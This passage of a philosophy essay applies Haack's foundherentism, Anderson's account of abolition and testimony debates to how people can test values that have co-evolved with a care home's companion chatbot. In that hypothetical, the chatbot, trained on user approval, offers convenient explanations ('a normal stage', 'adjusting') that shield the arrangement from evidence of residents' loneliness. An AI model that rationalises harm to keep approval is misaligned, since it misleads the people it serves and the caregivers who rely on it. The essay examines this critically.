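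In *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992), Haack shows that the wording of BonJour's requirement has two meanings, and that he needs both. It may mean that a person must believe she has spontaneous beliefs and that they are reliable. A coherentist can accept that, but someone could meet the requirement without ever having observed anything. Or it may mean that she must actually have beliefs that came from observation. That would guarantee some contact with the world, but justification would depend on where her beliefs came from, so the theory would no longer be coherentist. Haack points out that BonJour moves between the two meanings. He first says that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world", but a chapter later he drops the words "at least apparent".

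In 1997 BonJour conceded that any number of coherent systems could include the claim that their spontaneous beliefs are reliable and still describe the world in incompatible ways. He had earlier argued that an invented system would not stay coherent if somebody believed and applied it, because the spontaneous beliefs it predicted would not occur. But a person could discover this only by noticing which beliefs occur to her, and a strict coherentist cannot appeal to that awareness, only to more beliefs about it. BonJour gave up coherentism, though he still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component.

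Co-evolved values could easily fail in the same way as his requirement. Staff, residents and chatbot may all agree that the home always listens to its residents. This belief will fit well with everything else they think about the arrangement, but it may still be false. A belief that experience has tested one's values is only one more belief in the web. The home is better off if somebody can point to a time when a resident's bad evening led the staff to change their minds.

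### Is foundherentism just foundationalism?

BonJour also suspected Haack's theory was a kind of foundationalism. In what he considered the standard modest version of foundationalism, basic beliefs start with a little justification of their own, and coherence with other beliefs adds to it. He thought Haack had undermined her own alternative by saying that beliefs cannot justify one another by coherence alone. If they can't, any support they give one another must ultimately come from beliefs that experience justifies.

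Haack called this modest version "feeble foundationalism" and argued that it makes no sense. A person can believe there is a dog in the room only if they also have beliefs about dogs, where they are and their ability to recognise a familiar animal. Haack found it arbitrary that the feeble foundationalist treats these other beliefs as irrelevant to the first belief's initial justification, but then uses them to strengthen that justification.

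The foundationalist could instead call a belief basic if experience gives it some direct support. Haack replies that this does not single out a plausible class of beliefs, because experience can prompt even very theoretical ones. For example, a physicist may look into a bubble chamber and form a belief about what electrons are made of. Haack also says that BonJour confuses support with justification. She claimed that mutual support alone cannot justify beliefs about the world, which still allows beliefs to support one another.

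Peter Tramel took BonJour's side eleven years later. He argues that foundationalism answers an old question about where a series of beliefs ends if each is justified by the next. Foundationalists say it ends in justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. According to Tramel, Haack must give the same answer, because she calls experience a person's "ultimate" evidence and denies that coherence alone can justify beliefs. If every belief has some direct support from experience, then every belief is basic. The theory would still distinguish basic from derived beliefs, just as a will may still provide for secondary heirs after they have all died.

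Tramel's argument seems right if foundationalism means what he says it means. But if every belief is basic, and any belief can support or undermine any other, little remains of the original picture of a building on its foundations. Both sides accept that agreement among beliefs is not enough without experience, and that other beliefs can strengthen a belief that comes from experience. For testing values, these points matter more than the label. When a resident says that her evenings are lonely, staff may ask whether something else explains the feeling, but they can't dismiss her report merely because it fits badly with everything they believe.

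### What would the clues be in ethics?

Haack wrote about empirical beliefs, and few people have extended her theory to morality. Franco extends only part of it. To explain how moral judgments motivate people, she applies Haack's distinction between a belief as a state of mind and the content of that belief. She does not use Haack's crossword analogy to test those judgments.

The fullest attempt to answer this question is an undergraduate thesis, Cain's *Moral Foundherentism* (2013), which proposes that moral intuitions serve as clues. For Cain, an intuition has content and a distinctive feel, as when a moral claim simply seems true, but it is neither a belief nor an emotion. Cain applies Haack's argument against BonJour to the method of reflective equilibrium. If the method requires people only to believe that they have moral intuitions, they could be mistaking habit, brainwashing or conformity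 for intuition. If it requires them to have real intuitions, then justification depends partly on something besides coherence.

This repairs the theory's structure but leaves it with weak evidence. Habit and conformity can produce a real intuition as well as a mistaken belief that one has an intuition. An experience of a rabbit is normally evidence of a rabbit because a rabbit caused it. Cain offers several possible connections between intuitions and moral facts but does not choose among them. If a year of conversation has made independence seem obviously more important than company, the intuition is real and the person may report it accurately, but it is still a product of the influence we want to check.

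Lived consequences offer more promising clues. Pain is perhaps the best clue, since people can feel it whatever they believe about the arrangement that caused it. Whether pain reveals its own badness is a separate question. Emotions depend more on other beliefs, because people are usually sad or angry about something and can be mistaken about what it is. But emotions can still surprise the person who has them, as Diane's dismay did in Anderson's example. Such experiences are also far more common than research findings. Clough's *Getting to the Point* describes the kind of experience Anderson has in mind as "more informal and ubiquitous".

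Complaints are more complicated, because the listener and the speaker have different evidence. A daughter who complains that her mother sits alone every evening may have seen this herself, but the manager has only her word for it. Before he concludes that the mother is alone, he also needs beliefs about how often the daughter visits and whether she is likely to exaggerate. He should ask how well supported those beliefs are without relying on his confidence in the chatbot. If he doubts the daughter only because she criticises the arrangement, his doubt is circular.

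One advantage of failed plans is that the people who favoured a value often said in advance what they expected. Suppose the home brought in the chatbot partly so that residents would need less attention at night, and they now need more. The plan has failed by the home's own standard, and the staff rota will show it. The failure doesn't show which belief was wrong, since the chatbot may be a bad companion, or the home may have admitted frailer residents that year.

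### Learning to read the clues

Experience can't help people check their values if they can't understand it. In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), Michael DePaul argues that moral inquirers have to make their beliefs cohere, but that the usual methods for doing this are seriously flawed. He argues that inquirers also need a capacity for sensitive moral judgment. They therefore have to consider how their lives, and their experience of literature, film and theatre, have affected this capacity, and try to make sure that it is neither naive nor corrupted.

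For DePaul, experience can improve a person's ability to notice things, which is a different role from the one it has in Haack's crossword. A night alone in the home might teach the manager to hear something in "I'm fine" that he used to miss, even if it gave him no new fact about any resident. A good novel about old age might do the same. Haack's chick example is roughly parallel, since a trained chick sexer can see a difference that most people can't.

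It is hard for people to tell whether an experience has refined their own judgment or corrupted it. A year of conversation with a chatbot is also a formative experience, and it may leave the manager convinced that he has become more perceptive about independence. He would have to use that same judgment to decide whether he is right. It would help to compare his reactions with those of people whose formative experiences were different, such as a carer who has never used the chatbot. A disagreement wouldn't by itself show who is wrong, but it would give him a reason to look more closely.

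### Can a moral fact explain an observation?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that observation can support moral principles. In *Ethics and observation* (1977), he imagines someone who turns a corner and sees a group of young people pour petrol on a cat and set it on fire. She can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman is willing to call this an observation, because what people observe always depends on what they already believe. Even seeing that a cat is burning requires some knowledge of cats and fire.

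He then compares her with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's thought is evidence for his theory because the best explanation of it includes a real proton, which caused the trail. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, it would not be evidence for one. Harman says the burning of the cat and the onlooker's moral sensibility seem to explain her reaction completely, without our having to assume that the act really was wrong.

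Nicholas Sturgeon replied that wrongness does help to explain such reactions. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he asks what would have happened if the children had not been treating the cat wrongly. They would have been doing something else, such as stroking it, and the onlooker would not have judged it wrong. So her judgment did depend on the wrongness of the act.

Harman's defenders can insist on keeping the act exactly as it was and imagining only that it wasn't wrong. The onlooker would still have condemned it. According to Peped's *Summary* of the dispute, Sturgeon grants this but replies that it means imagining that our moral assumptions are wildly mistaken. The physicist would be no better off if his background theory were wildly mistaken. If vapour trails did not indicate protons and he still thought they did, he would "see" a proton that wasn't there. Sturgeon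 concludes that Harman has not found a special problem for ethics.

Sturgeon's reply works well for people who are entitled to trust their background moral beliefs. It helps little with co-evolved values, because those beliefs are the ones under suspicion. If a chatbot has helped teach a manager that independence matters most, his impression that leaving residents alone is respectful may be evidence only of what he was taught.

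Harman's question still helps sort clues. The manager's outlook is enough to explain his warm feeling about the arrangement, but it does not explain why a resident rings her bell at three in the morning. Her loneliness might explain that, and it is a fact about her life rather than a moral fact. Her ringing can therefore be evidence that she is lonely even if Harman's view of wrongness is correct.

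We need further beliefs to get from her loneliness to a moral conclusion. Harman himself allows that evidence can bear on a claim that explains no observation. Facts about the average American never explain what a particular American does, but we can still learn about the average from evidence about individual Americans. If "this arrangement is bad for the residents" similarly summarises facts about their sleep, health and loneliness, then evidence about those facts is evidence for the claim. Railton's account of a person's good has roughly this form. Someone who thinks badness is something more than such facts will want another argument.

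### A crossword in the care home

A carer who has always worked days holds four beliefs about the evening arrangement, which we can treat as a small crossword.

| Belief | Her direct evidence | Beliefs that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The residents are content in the evenings | They say they are fine, and they rate their chats highly | The chatbot gives them enough company |
| The chatbot gives them enough company | She has seen them talking to it | The residents are content |
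| They no longer want visitors | Nobody has asked for one | The residents are content and have enough company |
| The arrangement respects their independence | None | They no longer want visitors |

The beliefs fit together well, and some direct evidence supports the first three. Then the carer moves to the night shift. For two weeks the same five residents ring for her at about three in the morning, ask for nothing in particular, and try to keep her talking.

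This fits badly with the belief that they are content but does not refute it, since pain or new pills might be keeping them awake. She looks for more evidence and finds that their prescriptions have not changed, that the five seldom rang before the visits stopped, and that two residents whose families still come in the evening sleep through the night. Loneliness now explains her observations better than contentment does.

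Her belief that the chatbot is enough company for the residents then weakens too, because she had inferred it partly from their being content. Her only remaining evidence is that they talk to it a lot, which we would also expect of lonely people with nobody else to talk to.

Next she reconsiders why nobody asks for a visitor. While she thought the residents were content and had enough company, their silence looked like a choice. Now it seems just as likely that they have stopped expecting anyone to come. Her belief that the arrangement respects their independence rested only on their not wanting visitors, and she can no longer be confident of that. Because this belief had no evidence of its own, it has weakened more than any of the others, even though the night calls did not bear on it directly. She may still value independence as much as before.

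The day staff could still keep their old beliefs. Suppose they ask the chatbot about the calls, and it answers that broken sleep is a normal stage in learning to be independent. If that is true, the calls are compatible with everything they believed before. The carer can test this suggestion as she would test a crossing entry, by asking what supports it apart from the beliefs it would preserve. If its only support is the chatbot's answer, and the developer trained the chatbot on the approval of these same staff and residents, the suggestion has very little independent security.

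She could get better evidence by arranging evening visits for two of the five for a month and changing nothing for the other three. If only the two with visitors stop ringing, that supports loneliness as the explanation. If all five stop at about the same time, that gives some support to the idea of a passing stage, though five people are too few to settle it. The three without visitors might also have stopped because they had decided not to bother her, or because the chatbot had advised them not to. She would have to look in on them to see whether they were asleep before counting their silence as evidence of a passing stage.

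## What did the ending of slavery teach, and how?

The night carer had only a few colleagues to persuade, and her evidence was down the corridor. A society may find it harder to learn from experience that one of its values is wrong, especially if the people in power profit from that value. Elizabeth Anderson, who treats Diane's dismay and Mill's crisis as evidence about values, argues that societies did learn this way when they ended slavery.

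In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson asks how we can tell whether a change in a society's norms is progress without begging the question. If we judge the change by the norms we hold now, any change that people have come to accept will count as progress. The care home's manager had the same problem judging his own change of outlook.

She answers by looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms through a process of learning or discovery, that gives us some reason to think the new norms are better. She names two such processes, reducing bias and experiments in living. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she compares reducing moral bias to running a double-blind medical trial. Blinding gives us more reason to trust the result, though it doesn't guarantee that the result is true.

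Anderson is also broadly a contractualist: she thinks the principles of right and wrong are those everybody could agree to live under together. What people can accept is partly a matter of fact, so philosophers can't settle it alone, and someone's refusal to live under a rule is evidence about the rule. Her argument depends heavily on this premise, because a person who thought slaves' agreement didn't matter could watch them refuse and conclude nothing about right and wrong.

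### Why arguments moved so few slaveholders

Anderson (2015) finds that arguments like the Golden Rule did little in the United States against biases rooted in racism and social inequality, even though treating others as one would want to be treated seems incompatible with slavery. She argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many white abolitionists shared racist and authoritarian premises with their opponents.

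A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and believe that he obeyed it. Defenders of slavery argued at length that slaves were content, and that owners treated them better than Northern employers treated their workers, whom they laid off in recessions. Because applying the Golden Rule well depends on an accurate picture of the other person's life, a slaveholder who believed this false account of slaves' lives could imagine himself in a slave's place and find little to complain about.

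Opponents of slavery could make a similar mistake. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet held that slavery violated human rights, yet he wanted emancipation to take decades. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the political philosopher Agnes Tam recounts Anderson's explanation that Condorcet imagined slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that masters who had raped and murdered slaves could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

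Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately but slaves to be freed gradually, and Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias. It doesn't prove bias, since he might honestly have expected more upheaval from emancipation than from women's equality. But his fears about emancipation were predictions that events could test.

### Refusal as evidence

Anderson thinks that people with power over others find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right, and that those under their power have to correct them. She calls this correction "contention." People under others' power complain about the rules, demand new ones, and act so the old rules stop working smoothly. Slaves, for example, walked off plantations without passes, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs.

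Above all, slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to ask for owners, as Anderson points out in the interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics. This is strong evidence against the slaveholders' claim that slaves were better off than free workers, which would have led us to expect the opposite. Runaways risked terrible punishment, so they did not make the choice lightly.

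Rebellions are harder to interpret because they threaten people as well as inform them. Slaves in the British colony of Jamaica rebelled in December 1831. In a doctoral thesis, Griffith-Hughes (2003) finds that the rebellion convinced all sides that slavery could not continue in its existing form. British ministers may have learned that slaves found their condition intolerable. They also learned that keeping slavery might mean further uprisings, and they could act on that without caring how the slaves felt. Anderson thinks the powerful "won't really listen to reason" while they can routinely get their way. She may be right, but a concession doesn't show that the people who made it learned anything about morality.

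Contention also corrected the views of people who already opposed slavery. Tam reports Anderson's point that white abolitionists tended to describe the wrong of slavery as cruelty and material want, which called for sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists answered that they were owed freedom and dignity, with full political and legal rights. The two descriptions implied different lives for freed people.

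### What each side expected of emancipation

Abolition left open what free labour would be like. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson treats the arrangements that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living. She argues that in each country, freed people's participation led to more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have produced.

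Haiti was the French colony of Saint-Domingue when its slaves rose up in 1791. French commissioners abolished slavery there in 1793 but wanted to keep the export crops going. They and the Black general Toussaint Louverture, who later governed the colony, required former slaves to stay on the plantations in return for a share of the crop. Many labourers wanted land of their own. After independence, the government again tried to tie them to the estates with the Rural Code of 1826, but this largely failed, and Haiti became a country of small farmers.

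After the Civil War, planters in the United States hoped to keep freed people working in supervised gangs, now under yearly contracts. Southern legislatures helped by passing laws that let officials arrest Black people without jobs as vagrants. Freed families held out for plots they could work on their own. The usual compromise was sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot and gave the landowner part of the crop. This got families away from the gang and the overseer but left many in debt.

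Britain's Colonial Secretary, Lord Stanley, called emancipation in the British colonies a "mighty experiment". Parliament gave the owners £20 million in compensation and gave the slaves nothing. The law took effect on 1 August 1834, freeing children under six immediately and making the other slaves "apprentices". Apprentices owed their former owners forty and a half hours of unpaid work a week and could work for anyone for pay the rest of the time. Apprenticeship was meant to last six years for field workers and four for others, but it ended for everyone in 1838.

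Jamaica's planters expected freed people to leave the estates unless someone forced them to stay. Enslaved people there had long grown their own food on plots called provision grounds and sold the surplus at market, and the planters thought freed people would prefer to live off these plots. Abolitionists were more hopeful and looked forward to a free "peasantry". But *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) finds that the peasants both sides had in mind were plantation labourers rather than small farmers. Many on both sides assumed that success meant people working on the estates. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted.

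### What freed people did in Jamaica

The first day of apprenticeship passed peacefully, according to the governor, Lord Sligo. Troops went to only one estate, where people had gone on strike to demand immediate full freedom. The revenge that Condorcet had feared did not happen, though apprenticeship was a much smaller step than the immediate emancipation he had warned against.

Sugar production fell sharply, as the averages that Griffith-Hughes gives show.

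| Years | Main labour system | Average yearly sugar output |
|---|---|---|
| 1824–33 | Slavery | 68,465 tons |
| 1834–38 | Apprenticeship | 54,225 tons |
| 1839–46 | Free labour | 33,431 tons |

Output in the last period was about half of what it had been under slavery. The labour figures from the apprenticeship years are less gloomy. Sligo surveyed the estates three months into apprenticeship and found that apprentices were willing to do extra work on 68% of them and refused on 8%. Nobody had asked them on the rest. He reported that masters who treated people fairly had little trouble hiring.

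In May 1835 a meeting of planters in the parish of Trelawny declared that apprentices would not work beyond their compulsory hours and that planters would have to abandon the staple crops. That December the *Falmouth Post* compared the 1834 and 1835 crops on twenty estates in the parish. The total crop had risen by 9.7%, and only five estates reported a fall.

Most apprentices preferred set tasks to working in a gang under a driver, and some took lower wages from another planter to avoid their former owner. Planters also wanted mothers to bind their newly freed young children to the estates as apprentices, but mothers bound only nine of 39,013 children.

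There were soon more disputes than the special magistrates could settle, and Britain had to raise their number in Jamaica from 33 to 63. In one case, apprentices complained that their master, Thomas Mason, had let his fences rot, so cattle wandered in and destroyed their crops. He had also stopped giving them clothing and salt, but they cared less about that. They asked the court for the time off the law allowed them, so they could tend their plots.

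Once fully free, many people bought land. *Free Villages* reports that Jamaica had 883 freeholds under ten acres in 1840 and 20,724 in 1845. Stabroek News' *History This Week* (2009) reports that by 1842 freed people had founded nearly two hundred villages covering 100,000 acres.

The British government had planned to turn slaves into disciplined wage workers. But freed families who had land and grew their own crops could turn down estate work when the pay was poor. This gave them some say over how much of the week they worked for wages and for whom, which was closer to what they had been asking for.

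### Why prefer the freed people's reading?

Planters saw these results as a failure. Those at the Trelawny meeting wanted white families to settle in the interior, partly to set the apprentices "a valuable example of industry". According to Tam, Anderson describes white abolitionists who also took falling output and shorter hours as signs that former slaves could not handle freedom. The freed people spent the hours they withdrew from plantation work growing food, recovering from injuries and being with their families. Both sides could agree on how much sugar was produced and still disagree about whether emancipation had worked.

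Much of the fall in output had other causes, which is one reason to doubt the planters' reading. Griffith-Hughes notes that Jamaica's share of world cane sugar production dropped from 20% in 1820 to 11% in 1830, before emancipation. Cuba and Brazil were strong competitors, and many Jamaican estates were deep in debt. Planters who expected a labour shortage also planted fewer new canes and cut others too early, which helped cause the failure they had predicted. In Antigua, a more crowded island that skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once, sugar exports rose slightly over the next few years. Still, Jamaica's output fell fastest after full freedom, probably in part because people chose to work less on the estates.

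The charge of laziness was also a factual claim, and the evidence contradicted it. Former slaves saved money, bought thousands of plots, and cleared and farmed them, which lazy people would not have done. A planter could have checked this without first accepting that Black people's interests mattered as much as his own. Anderson adds that white people admired independence in themselves but saw idleness when a former slave wanted to be his own boss.

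Sugar output was a poor measure of whether free labour was good for the people doing it. It showed how far the planters were getting what they wanted, much as Robert Owen's measure of New Lanark did for him. Under slavery, the planters had got what they wanted with the whip. Freed people had lived under both systems, and many of them used their first savings to get further away from slavery.

That evidence is somewhat ambiguous, because some planters let livestock trample the provision grounds or charged high rents for them, and drove out people who would not pay. A family that left after such treatment may have been escaping a bad landlord rather than rejecting estate work. Sligo's survey supports this reading, since it suggests that many people would work on the estates on decent terms. Either way, these families were refusing the terms on offer, and they could do so because they had somewhere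 else to go.

None of this would have troubled a planter who cared only about sugar, just as misery alone could not move the landlord who cared nothing for his tenants. But few defenders of slavery said openly that slaves' happiness didn't matter. By claiming instead that slaves were happy, they accepted a standard by which the runaways and the freed people could prove them wrong.

### Did experience end slavery, or did politics?

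Many historians would object that this account gives learning too much credit. Brown thinks that it takes no great insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and that many people in eighteenth-century Britain saw this and did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that meat production is cruel and still eat meat. He argues that the American Revolution made slavery a political issue because Britons and American patriots each blamed the other for it. Opposing slavery then became useful to people who also had other aims, such as defending the British Empire or attacking it.

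In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown argues that ideals were never enough, and that ending slavery had to seem beneficial to important people. War also mattered, because Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars strong enough to push other countries into giving up the slave trade. Brown doubts they would have done so otherwise. He goes further in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, saying that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. Haiti looks like a clear exception, since its slaves had won their freedom decades before Britain freed its own.

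Tam raises a related objection about the 1807 law that banned the British slave trade but left slavery itself in place. She argues that most Britons already knew the trade was wrong but tolerated it because they tied national honour to prosperity and property rights. Abolitionists won by changing Britons' idea of what honour required, calling slavery a "national sin" and making the planters sound like foreigners. Formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part, but the movement was overwhelmingly white. Tam concludes that it wasn't the inquiry among equals that Anderson's theory calls for.

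The two philosophers even disagree about Anderson's opening example, John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says he had no moral doubts about the slave trade until abolitionists began to challenge it. Tam answers that he may have changed his mind before the movement started and only later dared to say so. If she is right, the movement gave him the courage to speak but didn't teach him that the trade was wrong.

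Economic explanations fit the law of 1833, which ended slavery itself, better than the law of 1807. Tam says the earlier law did not serve Britain's economic interests. Griffith-Hughes explains that by 1833 British taxpayers and consumers were paying to support West Indian sugar, manufacturers and merchants wanted free trade, and electoral reform had removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament. She still ranks the slaves' own actions as the most important cause of emancipation.

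Anderson could accept much of this. Tam quotes her as saying that persuading most individuals that slavery is wrong is not enough to change habits that rest on shared expectations. She could also distinguish why Parliament acted from what people learned afterwards. A drug trial run to make money can still show whether the drug works. Likewise, emancipation may have taught people something even if it began for reasons of power and reputation.

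This reply creates a problem, because Anderson's test is whether learning brought the change about. If national honour and political advantage were the main causes of the 1807 law, her test gives us little reason to call that law progress. Her case is stronger for what came after emancipation, and Brown's own evidence supports it. He says that nearly all abolitionists expected freed people to go on working much as before, only without slavery. Abolitionists may have needed no experiment to learn that slavery was wrong, but they had a poor idea of what freedom would mean to people who had never had it. Freed people corrected that idea by bargaining, by refusing and by buying land.

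### Do the winners write the verdict?

Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. If the slaveholders had won, historians might describe British emancipation as a failed experiment, cite the fall in Jamaica's sugar production, and say that society had learned from it. They too could claim to be judging the process.

Anderson can answer by comparing how the two verdicts came about. Slaveholders said that slaves were content while using terror to keep them from showing otherwise. But Jamaica's planters could say what they liked about emancipation. They kept their elected Assembly and collected nearly £6 million of the compensation, and the minutes of their angry meetings survive. In the 1830s they were hardly the losers or the freed people the winners. A verdict in the freed people's favour doesn't depend on having silenced the planters.

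The records have biases of their own, though. The apprentices' sworn complaints that Griffith-Hughes uses come from the papers of the Anti-Slavery Society, which had every reason to collect bad cases. The papers do not include the courts' decisions, so we don't know how many complaints the magistrates upheld. Records of land purchases and sugar harvests are less prone to this bias, because nobody made them to win an argument.

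Because almost everyone now agrees that ending slavery was progress, it illustrates Anderson's two processes well but is a weak test of whether they are reliable. A better test would also include cases in which people protested, resisted and tried new ways of living, but made things worse. According to the University of Bath's summary of her lecture on British abolition, social movements can be reactionary. After the Civil War, for example, many white Southerners fought, often violently, against Black people's new rights.

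Anderson could reply that those Southerners were defending their power over others, so their resistance protected a bias instead of correcting one. That seems right, but it means we have to know who has power over whom before we can tell what an act of resistance is evidence of. Runaway slaves had no doubt about who had power over them, whereas someone whose values have slowly come to match those of the people or systems she depends on may not notice that they have power over her.

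## When is the testimony of affected people evidence about values?

Testimony, what affected people say about what was done to them and how it went, is often the most direct evidence of what a value does to people. A runaway slave, for example, could say what was wrong with slavery. But people may keep quiet, lack the words, or be content with very little. A care home resident who rings her bell at three in the morning may have no answer when the carer asks what the matter is. If she says "I'm fine", the carer needs to know whether to take that at face value.

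### Complaints as a reason to look

The philosopher Philip Kitcher follows Dewey in thinking that people make moral progress by solving problems rather than by discovering moral truths that were there all along. Kitcher (2012) holds that societies have conducted "experiments of living" for tens of thousands of years to cope with the difficulties of social life. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he looks for a method that would make moral progress more reliable. He thinks slavery ended, and women gained opportunities, more slowly than necessary, according to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*.

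Kellogg's (2022) review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the eleven principles of Kitcher's method. The first principle provisionally counts a situation as a moral problem if any person or group resents the fact that accepted morality permits it. This includes a bigot's resentment of his neighbours' mixed marriage. A complaint doesn't establish that something is wrong, so people then have to decide which complaints are urgent, starting from a presumption of sympathy with those who complain, and discuss the urgent ones in what Kitcher calls an ideal conversation. This conversation must represent the perspective of everyone with a stake in the matter and consider only proposals consistent with the best available information. The participants must also engage with one another's needs and feelings.

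In the care home, one daughter's complaint that nobody told her the visits had stopped would be enough to raise the question. The conversation would then include residents, families, carers and the people who used to visit. If the manager defended the arrangement by saying that everyone sleeps well, the night carer's records would disprove it. Residents would be included because they know things about their evenings that nobody else does, though they could still be wrong about the cause or the remedy.

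Kitcher's tenth principle also requires societies to review from time to time, even when nobody objects, whether they can justify treating some ideals of life as unsuitable for certain groups. If everyone at the home assumes that people of ninety no longer make new friends, residents may not think to ask for help making any.

Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everybody and requiring participants to be virtuous. Some of the people affected will not be sympathetic listeners, and whoever decides that they fail the requirement gains the power to exclude them. Kellogg objects that real disputes seldom begin with an invitation to talk. In 1872 Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis, and when the registrar refused, she took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine men ruled against her. Kellogg argues that people's preferences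 rest on habits, which discussion alone rarely changes. That seems right, but it mainly concerns who gets a hearing, since Minor's testimony was as good in 1872 as it was in 1920, when American women won the vote.

### What social movements find out

Kitcher starts with a complaint and asks others to assess it. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Making Space for Justice* that people who protest together can also work out new moral ideas, a process she calls "engaged moral inquiry". She argues that injustice is more than the absence of justice, and that people can understand it only by looking closely at experiences of it. She thinks movements have learned from such experiences that justice requires both respect for people and compassion for their vulnerability to suffering, and that no familiar moral theory has adequately explained how the two combine.

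If she is right, testimony can change the standard by which people judge an arrangement. Freed people did this when they bought land, which showed that their idea of freedom differed from the abolitionists'. Residents might do it by explaining that they miss being useful to a visitor, which no survey of their comfort would have covered.

But members of a movement are not independent witnesses. They share slogans and leaders, and they learn from one another how to describe what happened to them. Moody-Adams separates progressive movements from regressive ones, which she says often begin as a backlash and reflect panic and fear. Her distinction is hard to use as a test, because people with a just complaint may be frightened too. We can learn more from what the members had experienced, and could have reported, before they met.

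### Carmita Wood and a harm without a name

Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University for eight years and rose from lab assistant to an office job in nuclear physics. Susan Brownmiller describes what happened to Wood there in *In Our Time* (1999), a history of the women's movement. A distinguished scientist would brush against Wood's breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started using the stairs to avoid him. She developed pains in her back and neck, and her right thumb went numb. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and left.

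When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, the claims investigator asked why she had left her job. She was "at a loss", in Brownmiller's words, which Willis quotes in an article on coercive control. She eventually said her reasons were personal. The office refused her claim, and she lost her appeal.

Blakemore recounts that in 1975 Wood took her story to Lin Farley, whom Cornell had hired the year before to teach a class on women and work. Farley belonged to a group of women who met to compare their experiences. All of them had been through something similar, and by Brownmiller's account none had ever told anyone. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a phrase for the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but wanted something that would also cover subtler behaviour, and somebody suggested "harassment".

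The meeting took place on 4 May 1975. According to Shame and Medicine's *Fred Cooper Seminar* (2024), the announcement of a talk based on the meeting's transcript, Wood and the other speakers often made sense of their experiences through shame and being alone.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the case famous in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She calls it a hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in understanding her own experience. The scientist also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but this did not disadvantage him. Such gaps tend to appear where the people affected have had little say in forming the concepts.

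Philosophers still disagree about how much Wood understood. She may have known quite well what was being done to her and lacked only a listener who would take it seriously. Her behaviour supports the view that she understood a good deal, because she must have known she wanted something to stop when she took the stairs every day and asked for a transfer. Some critics add that Fricker leaves out women of colour, who had already done a great deal to resist and make sense of harassment at work. However much Wood understood, her distress came before the phrase, so the phrase cannot have produced it.

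The stories of the women in Farley's group are also strong evidence because each woman had kept her experience to herself until they met, which makes them close to C. I. Lewis's independent witnesses. Later reports of harassment are less independent because people already had a name for it. Having a name helps people notice and report what they would otherwise have put up with, but it can also lead them to reinterpret something ambiguous.

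A good name for an experience should therefore fit details that people noticed before they heard the name. Suppose a resident cannot say what is wrong with her evenings, and the chatbot suggests that she is "adjusting". She has been leaving her door open at night to hear people in the corridor. Loneliness would explain the open door, but "adjusting" would fit equally well if she had kept it shut. People who believe that a chatbot has harmed them may also struggle to describe what is wrong, sometimes with a chatbot suggesting the words.

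### Contentment that comes from having few options

Wood knew that she was unhappy. Testimony is harder to interpret when people live badly but sincerely say that they are satisfied. An adaptive preference is a preference or contentment formed by adjusting to poor options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster took as his model the fox in Aesop's fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he does not want them.

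The economist Amartya Sen thinks this often happens to the poor, and to women in particular. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) writes that a woman in a very unequal household who sees no chance of change may avoid disappointment by "cutting desires to shape". He argues that severe inequalities often last because the people they disadvantage come to accept them as legitimate and so do not protest.

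His best-known evidence comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out a survey in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949), in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, published the results. Sen cites these figures from it in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985):

| Answer about own health | Widowers | Widows |
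|---|---|---|
| "Ill" or "indifferent" | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| "Indifferent" only | 45.6% | 0% |

Sen doubts that the widows were so much healthier. He reads the figures as a sign that the widows had come to expect poor health and no longer thought it worth mentioning.

Subtracting the second row from the first shows that 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows called themselves ill. The groups hardly differed on illness, for which there is something like a medical standard, and nearly all of the gap comes from the vaguer answer, "indifferent" health. This fits Sen's reading, since a person can more easily convince herself that her health isn't "indifferent" than that she doesn't have a fever. But the figure for widows in "indifferent" health is exactly zero, so the interviewers, or relatives answering on the widows' behalf, may never have used that category for them.

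The percentages also don't measure how ill the widows really were. Sen has to rely on other evidence for that, which shows that Indian women received less food and medical care than men. He also notes that India had only 93 women for every 100 men, although women tend to outlive men when both get similar care. With the sex ratio found in Africa, India would have had about 30 million more women. This is strong evidence of neglect that doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. But the excess deaths he describes were among women and girls under 35, and many widows would have been older than that.

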